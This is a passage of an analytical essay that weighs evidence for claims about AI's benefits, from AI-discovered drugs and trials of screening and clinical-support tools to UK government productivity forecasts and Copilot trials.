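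AI could also help by choosing better candidates. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and each failure uses up years, money and willing patients. Neerav Kaushal, an expert on AI and molecular biology at Michigan Technological University, compares finding a drug to walking down a mountain, and told CBS News that AI helps researchers both find the right valley and reach it faster. If twice as many candidates succeeded, twice as many drugs would arrive each year, even if trials took as long as they do now. Patients in the 2040s would benefit greatly. But the first of the extra drugs would still take as long to arrive as drugs do now, so a higher success rate alone isn't enough to meet a 2036 deadline.

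Some companies are producing the missing data. Transformer describes biotechnology firms that run many laboratory experiments to create training sets for future AI systems, some using robots to test hundreds of tissue samples in parallel. This should help most with questions that researchers can answer by testing tissue, and much less with how a disease spreads between organs over ten years, which they would need to know for Alzheimer's and many cancers.

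All this makes it plausible that medical progress will speed up greatly, but much less plausible that it will speed up tenfold by 2036. Eric Kelsic, the chief executive of the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer but will "absolutely" be a critical part of how people cure it.

### What to look for by 2030

Some results that companies will announce before 2030 would hardly help to decide between the two sides. Both sides expect AI to design many more promising molecules, so a large number of them would not be evidence for either. The first approval of an AI-discovered drug would be welcome, but critics can also expect one by 2030, because such a drug would probably have entered trials some years before the 2026 forecast. Cancer deaths won't be much help by then either, because even on the essay's timetable the big gains would only be starting.

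The length of trials would be far more informative. If drugs that entered human trials in 2026 and 2027 are reaching approval by the end of 2030, for common diseases as well as rare ones, then AI or something else has eased the main bottleneck. Amodei's case would also be stronger if regulators had accepted new biomarkers for cancer or Alzheimer's by then, provided that long-term follow-up confirmed that they predict survival or memory loss. A clearly higher success rate in late trials for drugs that AI helped to choose would support his case too, as long as researchers had listed all the candidates in advance and compared them with similar drugs for the same diseases. Without the list, companies could label their successes as AI drugs and leave out their failures.

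The critics would be right about the timetable if by 2030 laboratory work had become much faster but trials still took as long and failed as often as before. Their case would be even stronger if no treatment that could eliminate most cases of a common cancer had reached late trials by then. For the forecast to come true, in under six years such treatments would have to finish testing, win approval and reach patients worldwide, and there would have to be comparable success against Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness.

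## What medical trials of AI have shown

The cures AI companies forecast depend mostly on systems nobody has built, but doctors already use AI to read scans and check prescriptions. Researchers have tested some of these tools in randomised trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, finds that for image-based tasks, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy.

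### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way to screen with fewer readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government paid for the trial.

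In the trial's first results, which covered 80,033 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1, a difference that could just barely be due to chance. In a later analysis, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0. That is 29% more cancers, and the radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

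A screening programme can find more cancers without helping anyone. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have troubled the woman who has them. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery and worry for no gain. Software that was good only at spotting harmless tumours would still raise the detection rate. For this reason, one expert who commented on the interim result for the Science Media Centre wanted to see the cancers broken down by grade and type.

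*Interval cancers* are a better test. These are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They are often aggressive. If AI helps radiologists catch dangerous tumours early, there should be fewer interval cancers. Finding harmless tumours wouldn't change the number, because they would never have caused symptoms.

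Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described this as a 12% reduction, but chance could easily produce a gap of eleven women among 106,000. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

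The researchers designed the trial to test only whether AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse. The worst plausible figure was 18%, so it narrowly passed. The trial doesn't prove that radiologists miss fewer dangerous cancers with AI, but it gives good evidence that they can do far less reading without missing many more. That matters to any health service that is short of radiologists.

Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But overdiagnosis also raises sensitivity, because each harmless tumour found at screening counts as a cancer caught. If AI had raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 but prevented no interval cancers, leaving them at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. That rise is about two-thirds of the improvement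 the study found.

Some evidence suggests that the extra cancers mattered. The European panel notes that most of them were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as evidence against overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), though the researchers presented that comparison as descriptive only. Per 1,000 women, AI raised detection by 1.4 cancers while interval cancers fell by only 0.2, so most of the extra cancers would have surfaced after more than two years, or never. Longer follow-up could help show how many belong to each group.

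Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found about 18% higher detection with AI in Germany, which is encouraging but weaker evidence because radiologists chose when to use the software. Neither study shows whether using AI in screening reduces deaths from breast cancer.

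### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns, provide much of Kenya's primary care, often with no doctor to consult. Penda Health, a network of clinics based in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult to check the officers' work. It uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to read an officer's notes during a visit. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow mark means it has a suggestion the officer may want to look at. A red alert warns of possible danger. The officer has to acknowledge the alert but can ignore the advice.

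Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home.

Penda first tested the tool in early 2025 by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

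OpenAI paid for the study, helped to analyse it and chose the physicians who reviewed the notes. When two of them read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was an error only slightly more often than chance would predict. Neither problem accounts for the result, because the physicians didn't know which notes came from the AI group, and random disagreement between them would tend to hide a difference rather than create one.

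A bigger problem is that the physicians were grading notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to fill gaps in notes. If a clinician looks in every child's ears but records it only when the software prompts her, her notes will improve without any change in her care. The errors were also only loosely related to how patients fared. The published figures imply that the physicians saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only 4.3% of patients seen without AI said eight days later that they felt no better. With AI the figure was 3.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

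A second trial, which began just after the first study ended, measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which includes deaths and symptoms that don't clear up. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%).

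Michigan Public, carrying a report by the US broadcaster NPR, described a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw count of failures was slightly higher with AI, and the decrease appears only after a statistical adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the split of patients between the two groups varied widely by clinic. At one clinic the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw totals mix the effect of the clinic with the effect of the software. But the adjusted range runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that patients did better.

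The tool may still prevent some failures that the trial was too small to detect. About 94 failures were expected in each group, and chance alone can easily shift that count by 15 or 20, enough to hide a reduction of ten. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend the trial. Its results make a large effect unlikely, since the plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

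Fourteen days may also be too short to measure the benefit of the tool's most valuable catches. A baby with an undetected heart defect could recover from his cold within a week, and the trial would count him as a success.

The second trial again found better notes. A panel of Kenyan family physicians read 2,000 sets of notes and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan more favourably when the officer had AI. But the researchers found no clear difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

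This may be partly because clinicians often didn't take the advice. The experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. Korom and colleagues had seen something similar. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and by 13% after Penda began coaching its staff and showing them how they compared with colleagues. A clinic that buys the software but doesn't coach its staff may benefit much less.

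The tool cost only about 4 cents per patient to run, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. These figures exclude the cost of building the system and training people to use it. Penda already audited its clinicians regularly, so a weaker clinic might gain more from the tool if it keeps electronic records that the software can read.

### A small trial of a drug for lung fibrosis

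Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs, and patients typically survive for two to four years after diagnosis. Current drugs can slow the disease but not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, used AI to look for a protein that drives the scarring, settled on TNIK, and then used a second AI system to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. In its announcement of the drug's latest trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) says early-stage discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years.

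Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase I trials mainly check safety, often in healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for a good dose and early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials test whether the drug works in a larger group. Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial involved 71 patients at 22 sites in China. For 12 weeks, doctors gave them either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting.

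*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the trial achieved its main purpose of checking safety, although some patients had liver problems, diarrhoea or low potassium. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can blow out after a full breath. Patients on the highest once-daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3. This is encouraging because people with this disease normally lose capacity and larger doses seemed to work better.

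But the trial split 71 patients into four groups of about 18. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, the paper that reported the trial, gives a 95% range of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the change at the highest dose, and of −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo. Given those ranges, the gap of 119 millilitres between the groups could plausibly be anything from about −11 to 248, so the drug might help a great deal or not at all. The company could also pick its headline figure from three dosing schedules, and the best of three noisy results tends to overstate the true effect. Lung capacity is a surrogate measure for what patients want, which is to breathe comfortably and live longer.

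Pamrevlumab, a drug for the same disease developed without AI, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 48-week trial with 103 patients, a larger and longer trial than rentosertib has had. It still failed later, in a Phase III trial with 356 patients in 2023.

AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators asked for longer trials with more varied patients from around the world. Insilico announced a Phase III trial in July 2026. It will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks, which should be long enough to tell a lasting benefit from a temporary one. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* notes that in China the company skipped Phase IIb, normally a larger study of the dose. Skipping it saves time but leaves more questions for the final trial. The result can't arrive before the second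 half of 2027, and recruiting 320 people with a rare disease will probably push it later.

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the drug will be the first of its kind "if we outperform the standard of care and show a disease modifying effect" (quoted in Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

### The rest of the pipeline

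*AI-designed Drug Rentosertib Advances Into Phase III Trial for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Chung, 2026) describes rentosertib as one of the most advanced drug candidates to have come from AI. Its developer, Insilico, has nominated 31 candidates, and regulators have cleared 13 for human trials, but rentosertib is the company's first to enter Phase III. Transformer found that no drug its makers call AI-discovered has reached the market.

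*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure how such drugs perform. It covers drugs from companies built around AI, up to the end of 2023. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, has published success rates for all drugs between 2011 and 2020, which allow a comparison.

| Stage | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | All drugs |
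|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| Phase III | No results | 58% |

The impressive Phase I figure suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether researchers were right about the disease, and the evidence there is thin. Four successes out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI-discovered drugs may do no better than others at this stage.

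The number of new medicines depends heavily on whether AI improves results in Phase II as well as Phase I. At the industry's usual rates, including a 91% chance that regulators approve a drug once its maker applies, about 8% of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. If AI improved only Phase I, 13% would. If the 40% success rate in Phase II also held up, 18% would, more than double the usual share. That would be a huge achievement, even though more than 80% of candidates would still fail.

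These counts depend on what "AI-discovered" means, and people use the label for drugs that involved very different amounts of work by AI. Rentosertib fits it better than most, since AI helped to choose the target and design the molecule, though chemists still had to make and test the candidates. Insilico calls the target, TNIK, novel, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* calls it well-characterised and credits AI with augmenting the search.

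The psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which succeeded in Phase III trials in late 2025, is harder to classify. Its designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of molecules and used machine learning in a supporting role. If it reaches the market, it could count as the first approved AI drug, but only under a broad definition of the term.

In 2020, researchers at the company BenevolentAI used an AI system to search for possible Covid-19 treatments and identified baricitinib, an already approved arthritis drug. In the RECOVERY trial, which included more than 8,000 hospital patients in Britain, 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. American regulators approved it for severe Covid-19 in 2022. AI did not discover the molecule, but the evidence that it helps patients is much stronger than for any drug that AI designed. It is hard to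 say how many of the lives saved to credit to the software, because doctors were trying many drugs that calm the immune system and might have reached this one anyway.

### Watson for Oncology

Hospitals in several countries bought an earlier medical AI product, IBM's Watson for Oncology, without evidence of this kind. IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company soon turned to cancer. In October 2013, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that Watson would support the hospital's mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. Meanwhile, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, trained Watson for Oncology, a separate product, to recommend treatments.

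Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. In one study at an Indian hospital, it matched a specialist panel's recommendations in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. Agreement is a poor measure of benefit, because a system that always agrees with the specialists adds nothing for their patients, and the agreement rate doesn't show who was right when they differ. The system could still help a hospital with no specialists, but testing that would require comparing patients treated with and without it.

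MD Anderson's project was the first to fail. The hospital shelved it before doctors used it in routine care, and university auditors reported in 2016 that it had cost $62 million. The auditors examined contracts and spending, not whether the technology worked. In September 2017 the health news site STAT reported that Watson for Oncology was falling far short of IBM's claims and that no published study had shown its effect on patients. A year later STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The trainers had used a small number of invented patients instead of real records. In one test case, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man who was already bleeding severely. STAT found no sign that the advice had harmed a real patient.

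STAT published its first investigation about five and a half years after IBM's Watson partnership with Memorial Sloan Kettering began. IBM agreed to sell most of its Watson health business in January 2022, almost ten years after the partnership began. The correction was slow partly because IBM could sell the software without a trial of patient outcomes, which left auditors and journalists to find the problems. Watson's failure shows that a claim can last for years if nobody measures the outcome, but it is weak evidence about how today's language models will perform, because they work very differently.

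### From better tools to the end of a disease

The Swedish and Kenyan trials are good reasons to expect AI to become a normal part of medicine. They are much weaker evidence that it will end cancer or Alzheimer's. AI should already be able to help radiologists read mammograms whether it is going to cure most cancers by 2036 or only be a useful tool. The trial results were about as likely in either case, so by Bayes' rule they should change belief in the larger promise only slightly.

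Screening software can also learn from huge numbers of old mammograms with known answers, while the search for cures has no comparable data. Screening finds cancers that have already formed, so even perfect screening would not reduce the number of women who develop breast cancer.

Supporting the larger claim would require showing that success with one drug carries over to others. One successful Phase III trial of rentosertib would show that AI can produce a working drug. Successful Phase III trials of several AI-produced drugs, from different companies and for diseases with unrelated causes, would suggest a general method. The results would have to include survival or lasting remission, not only surrogates such as lung capacity. Comparing teams that search for treatments with AI to similar teams that search without it would also help.

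Showing that AI has ended a disease would also require population figures. Drugs that cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients have existed for over a decade, yet the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people were living with the infection in 2022. Most of them didn't know they had it, and only about a fifth of all those infected had received treatment. So even if a company is right that AI will find a cure for a disease, the disease may not soon be gone. To check whether AI had ended it, researchers would have to track new cases and deaths across whole countries and compare any fall with what better screening, less smoking and existing drugs would have achieved anyway.

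## The British government's productivity forecasts and its own trials

Governments don't have to test an AI office assistant before they forecast the savings, but the British government did run a trial. It lasted three months, involved 20,000 civil servants and finished at the end of 2024. In January 2025 the government published two very large estimates of what AI and other digital technology could be worth to the country.

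### The £47 billion and the £45 billion

The first estimate came with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a 50-point plan to spread AI through the economy and public services. In its press release of 13 January, the UK government cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could raise British productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year if the country fully embraced it. It said these gains could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year over a decade. *UK Government signs off sweeping AI action plan*, an article in The Digital Insider, attributes the £47 billion figure to the Treasury.

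The words "as much as", "if" and "up to" show that this forecast is the top of a range under the most favourable conditions. The £47 billion is also oddly small for a forecast of productivity growing 1.5 percentage points faster each year. Britain's economy produces a little under £3 trillion a year, so a single boost of 1.5% is worth about £45 billion. If productivity grew 1.5 points faster every year for ten years, the economy would end up about 16% larger than otherwise, a gain of more than £400 billion a year. The £47 billion therefore seems to count only the new gain that each year adds. Someone who finds that figure believable may not realise how much faster the economy would have to grow to reach it.

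Eight days later the government published the second estimate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025). The review estimated that full digitisation of the public sector could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called this a "£45bn jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right", according to Civil Service World's *DSIT previews 'Humphrey' AI package for civil servants in £45bn productivity drive*.

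Only part of the forecast savings depends on AI. In a written answer of April 2025, published on Parallel Parliament as *Electronic Government* (2025), ministers attributed £36 billion to automating routine tasks, £4 billion to moving services online and £6 billion to reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Richard Pope, a former civil servant, told MPs that AI had become "synonymous with savings", although older digital methods and better design could produce some of them.

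That month, the minister Feryal Clark explained the method in a letter to the House of Commons committee that oversees science and technology. The Computer Weekly article *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that officials had scaled up an internal analysis of central government, the health service and the police to cover the whole public sector. The £36 billion was the cautious end of a range that ran up to £72 billion. Clark gave no date for the savings. She said departments still had to work out what the projects would cost, so nobody could yet say whether the plan would save money overall. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the committee that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess".

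The Treasury didn't include the £45 billion in its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament as *Public Sector* (2025), a minister explained that the figure was a long-term estimate. The review instead included almost £14 billion of planned efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, £9 billion of them in the health service, according to the IFS, an economic research institute. The technology department, which had published the £45 billion figure, committed to gains of £32 million a year. In a hearing recorded by the UK Parliament, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, calculated that this was less than 0.5% of the department's budget.

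Ministers used the larger figure to argue for reform and, prudently, a much smaller one to plan spending. But anyone who saw only the speeches would have thought the government was far more confident than its budget implied. In June 2026 the committee published *Rewiring the state*. Beyond the Vote's summary of the report lists "hype" among the barriers to reform that the MPs identified, with the unsupported £45 billion as the example.

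### A language model reads the job adverts

By the end of 2025, government researchers had a much more detailed estimate, though only for the civil service. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) collected 193,497 civil service job adverts for *Beyond Automation*. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to list the tasks in each advert and score each of the 1.54 million tasks from 0 to 1 for its exposure to AI.

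The researchers then converted the scores into money. They had no records of how long staff spend on each task, so they assumed that each task in a job advert takes three-quarters as much time as the one above it. They treated any task that scored 0.7 or more as one AI could take over completely. If those tasks filled at least 80% of a job, they counted the whole salary as a cost saving. If the share was smaller, they counted that share of the salary as a productivity gain.

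One of their examples is a visa job with six tasks. The first two, processing visit visas and remote printing, score 0.8 and 0.9 and together take up 53% of the assumed week. On a salary of £40,000 (a round number for illustration), that is a gain of about £21,000 a year. If all six tasks took equal time, the gain would be about £13,000. The third task, handling complex visa applications, scores 0.6 and therefore adds nothing. If the language model had given it 0.7, the gain would have been about £28,000.

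The calculation gave a total of £6.3 billion a year, made up of £5.2 billion in productivity gains and £1.1 billion in cost reductions. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), a guide for officials who write funding bids, puts the £1.1 billion at 5.3% of the pay bill, which implies a pay bill of about £21 billion. The £6.3 billion total is about 30% of that. To save that much, AI would have to do every high-scoring task without anyone spending time checking the results, and staff would have to fill the freed hours with work worth as much as their pay. The formula also does not subtract the cost of the software.

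The guide also appears to be wrong in equating the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which would value a civil servant's time at £1,000 an hour. At £20 an hour, £5.2 billion would pay for 260 million hours. Officials are supposed to use these figures when they ask for money, so they could repeat the mistake.

More seriously, a score of 0.8 is a language model's judgement of a sentence in an advert, not a record of an AI tool processing visas. Such scores can help a department choose where to run a trial, but they can't replace the trial. Still, the method is much more open than the one behind the £45 billion figure. The government has put the code for it online, so outsiders can change the assumptions and see how the results change. The £45 billion figure is older, and Clark's explanation of it, as Computer Weekly reported it, didn't mention a language model.

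### What 20,000 civil servants reported

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches files. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports on a trial in which 20,000 staff in 12 organisations had licences from the end of September to the end of December 2024. In a survey towards the end, 7,115 of them estimated how much time Copilot saved them each day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The researchers used the middle of each range, except that they counted "more than an hour" as 60 minutes, and calculated an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

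About 82% of respondents didn't want to go back to working without the tool, and several dyslexic or dyspraxic staff said it helped them greatly with writing. Those are real benefits, and a survey is a sensible way to learn about them, but it is a poor way to measure time saved. The report describes no comparison group, and nobody timed the work to check the estimates. The researchers said that the savings were self-reported and that they couldn't establish how people had used the time. Microsoft's *AI Data Drop* calls the trial a "user perception study".

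Keen users may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Among respondents, 39% said they used Copilot several times a day. At the Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, Microsoft's records showed that only about 30% of licence holders used it at all on an average working day. The two groups aren't identical, but the gap is what one would expect from such a bias.

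A separate trial at the Department for Work and Pensions found a smaller time saving. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 of the department's staff, mainly in central office roles, saved an average of 19 minutes a day.

### What one department found when it watched people work

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), rests mostly on 300 diaries. For one week, staff wrote down each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it.

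The diaries were still self-reports, but the department corrected them by counting time as a loss if someone threw away what Copilot had produced or did a task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour, since many people made pictures they didn't need. The saving for drafting documents fell least, from 1.5 hours to 1.3.

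The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst then marked the work for accuracy, without knowing who had used the tool.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
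| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

So few people took part that one slow typist could change a row of this table, and the department treated the results only as a supplement. But they illustrate two things that the larger survey couldn't detect. First, people with Copilot made slides much faster, but the slides were much worse, so measuring only time would have made a loss of quality look like a gain. Second, people reported in the diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the people whom the evaluators timed were slower with it.

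The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity. The evaluators said that this was not a key aim and that they had collected little data on it, so the result doesn't show that productivity stayed flat. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement, but only six were interviewed. The evaluation also isn't fully independent of the larger trial, because the department took part in both.

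### From 26 minutes to a national figure

When the UK government announced the larger trial, it said the savings were like giving 1,130 people "a full year back" every year. That figure can be reconstructed from the saving of 26 minutes a day, which comes to about 13 working days a year. If 20,000 people each save 13 days, they save 260,000 days in total. At 230 working days a year, that is about 1,130 years of work.

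Now extend it to the whole civil service, which has the equivalent of 516,150 full-time staff:

516,150 × 13 ÷ 230 ≈ 29,200 years of work

The pay bill implies an average of about £40,000 per person, so the time saved is worth roughly £1.2 billion a year. This figure relies on several untested assumptions. One is that the 12,885 licence holders who didn't answer the survey saved as much time as those who did. If they saved half as much, the average falls to under 18 minutes and the total to about £790 million. Another is that people spend the time they save on work of equal value. In the Business and Trade interviews, some staff spent it on strategic work and others went for a lunchtime walk. If half of that smaller saving goes into useful work, the total falls to about £400 million. Licences for everyone at Microsoft's list price of $30 a month would cost around £140 million a year, which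 leaves roughly £250 million.

The two discounts are invented, and the true values could be higher or lower. But neither is extreme, and together with the licence fee they remove almost four-fifths of the original figure. The calculation also makes no adjustment for the most important assumption, that respondents could tell how much time they had saved.

Even the undiscounted figure offers little support for the £45 billion. If all of Britain's roughly six million public-sector workers saved 26 minutes a day, including the nurses, teachers and soldiers who rarely use Word, the time saved would be worth about £14 billion a year at the same average pay. That is well under half of the £36 billion that ministers expected from automation. To reach £36 billion, AI would have to take over large parts of jobs, which neither trial tested.

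### Why people misjudge the time they save

The clearest evidence on whether people can judge their own time savings comes from programmers. METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing on large open-source projects they knew well. For each of the 246 tasks, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

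The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the developers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. Waiting is easier than writing code, and people may think easier work took less time than it did. The developers also did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI. The civil servants had a harder question to answer, because the survey asked for a daily average over three months of meetings, emails and drafts, whereas the developers knew how long their tasks had taken.

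The 19% slowdown is out of date. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old, and METR warned at the time that the result might not apply to other programmers or later tools. In February 2026 it published early results from a follow-up begun in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now seemed to be about 18% faster with AI (the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits seemed to be about 4% faster. METR thought even these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the work where AI helped most, and METR decided to change the design.

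The slowdown is therefore not evidence against today's tools, but the misjudgement still matters because people can misjudge their speed whether or not AI helps them. Someone who can feel 20% faster while being 19% slower could also feel 20% faster while being twice as fast. The British trials also tested an older tool, the Copilot of late 2024, so neither the poor spreadsheets nor the 26 minutes is a reliable guide to what an office would get from a current version.

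### More code, but not as many more products

Some workplace studies count finished work rather than relying on people's memory. The government's guide to benefits cites research of this kind on customer support agents serving real customers. Agents with an AI assistant handled 14% more enquiries an hour, and low-skilled agents handled 34% more.

The newest figures for programming are larger. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that the number of pull requests at one firm had risen to 2.09 times its baseline. A pull request is a batch of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to approve. A doubling is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI still slows programmers down. But a pull request can be a major new feature or a corrected spelling mistake, and if AI makes small changes easier, people will submit more of them. The firm may also be unusual.

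Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked software beyond the coding stage, through to release and download. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase, so there was little sign that more people wanted the software.

A bottleneck could explain much of the gap, just as slow human trials limit what faster laboratory work can do for new drugs. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval take the rest. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, each release takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8, or about 77% of the old time, so the team can produce 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to fit the gap, but it is not an unreasonable share. If this explanation is right, the coding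 gain is real, but most of it won't show up in the number of releases until firms speed up the other steps.

There is a similar gap in profits. In its August 2026 survey, McKinsey, a consulting firm, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. That figure could overstate or understate AI's benefits. It again relies on managers' estimates, and "any effect" may be tiny. But a flat share could hide growing effects at the firms that already had one. Competition can also lead firms to pass the gains on to customers as lower prices, which benefits the public without changing profits.

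### Small and large forecasts for the economy

Economists who forecast the effect of AI on whole countries disagree by more than a factor of ten, and most of the disagreement comes down to a few numbers. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known small estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI affects by the average saving on that work. From earlier studies he took it that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the American economy, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years. That is 4.6% of all tasks. He put the average cost saving on them at about 14.4%:

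0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

So he expected AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66% over the whole decade. The IMF's upper figure for Britain would compound to about 16%. The two figures measure slightly different things in different countries, but definitions can't account for a gap that wide.

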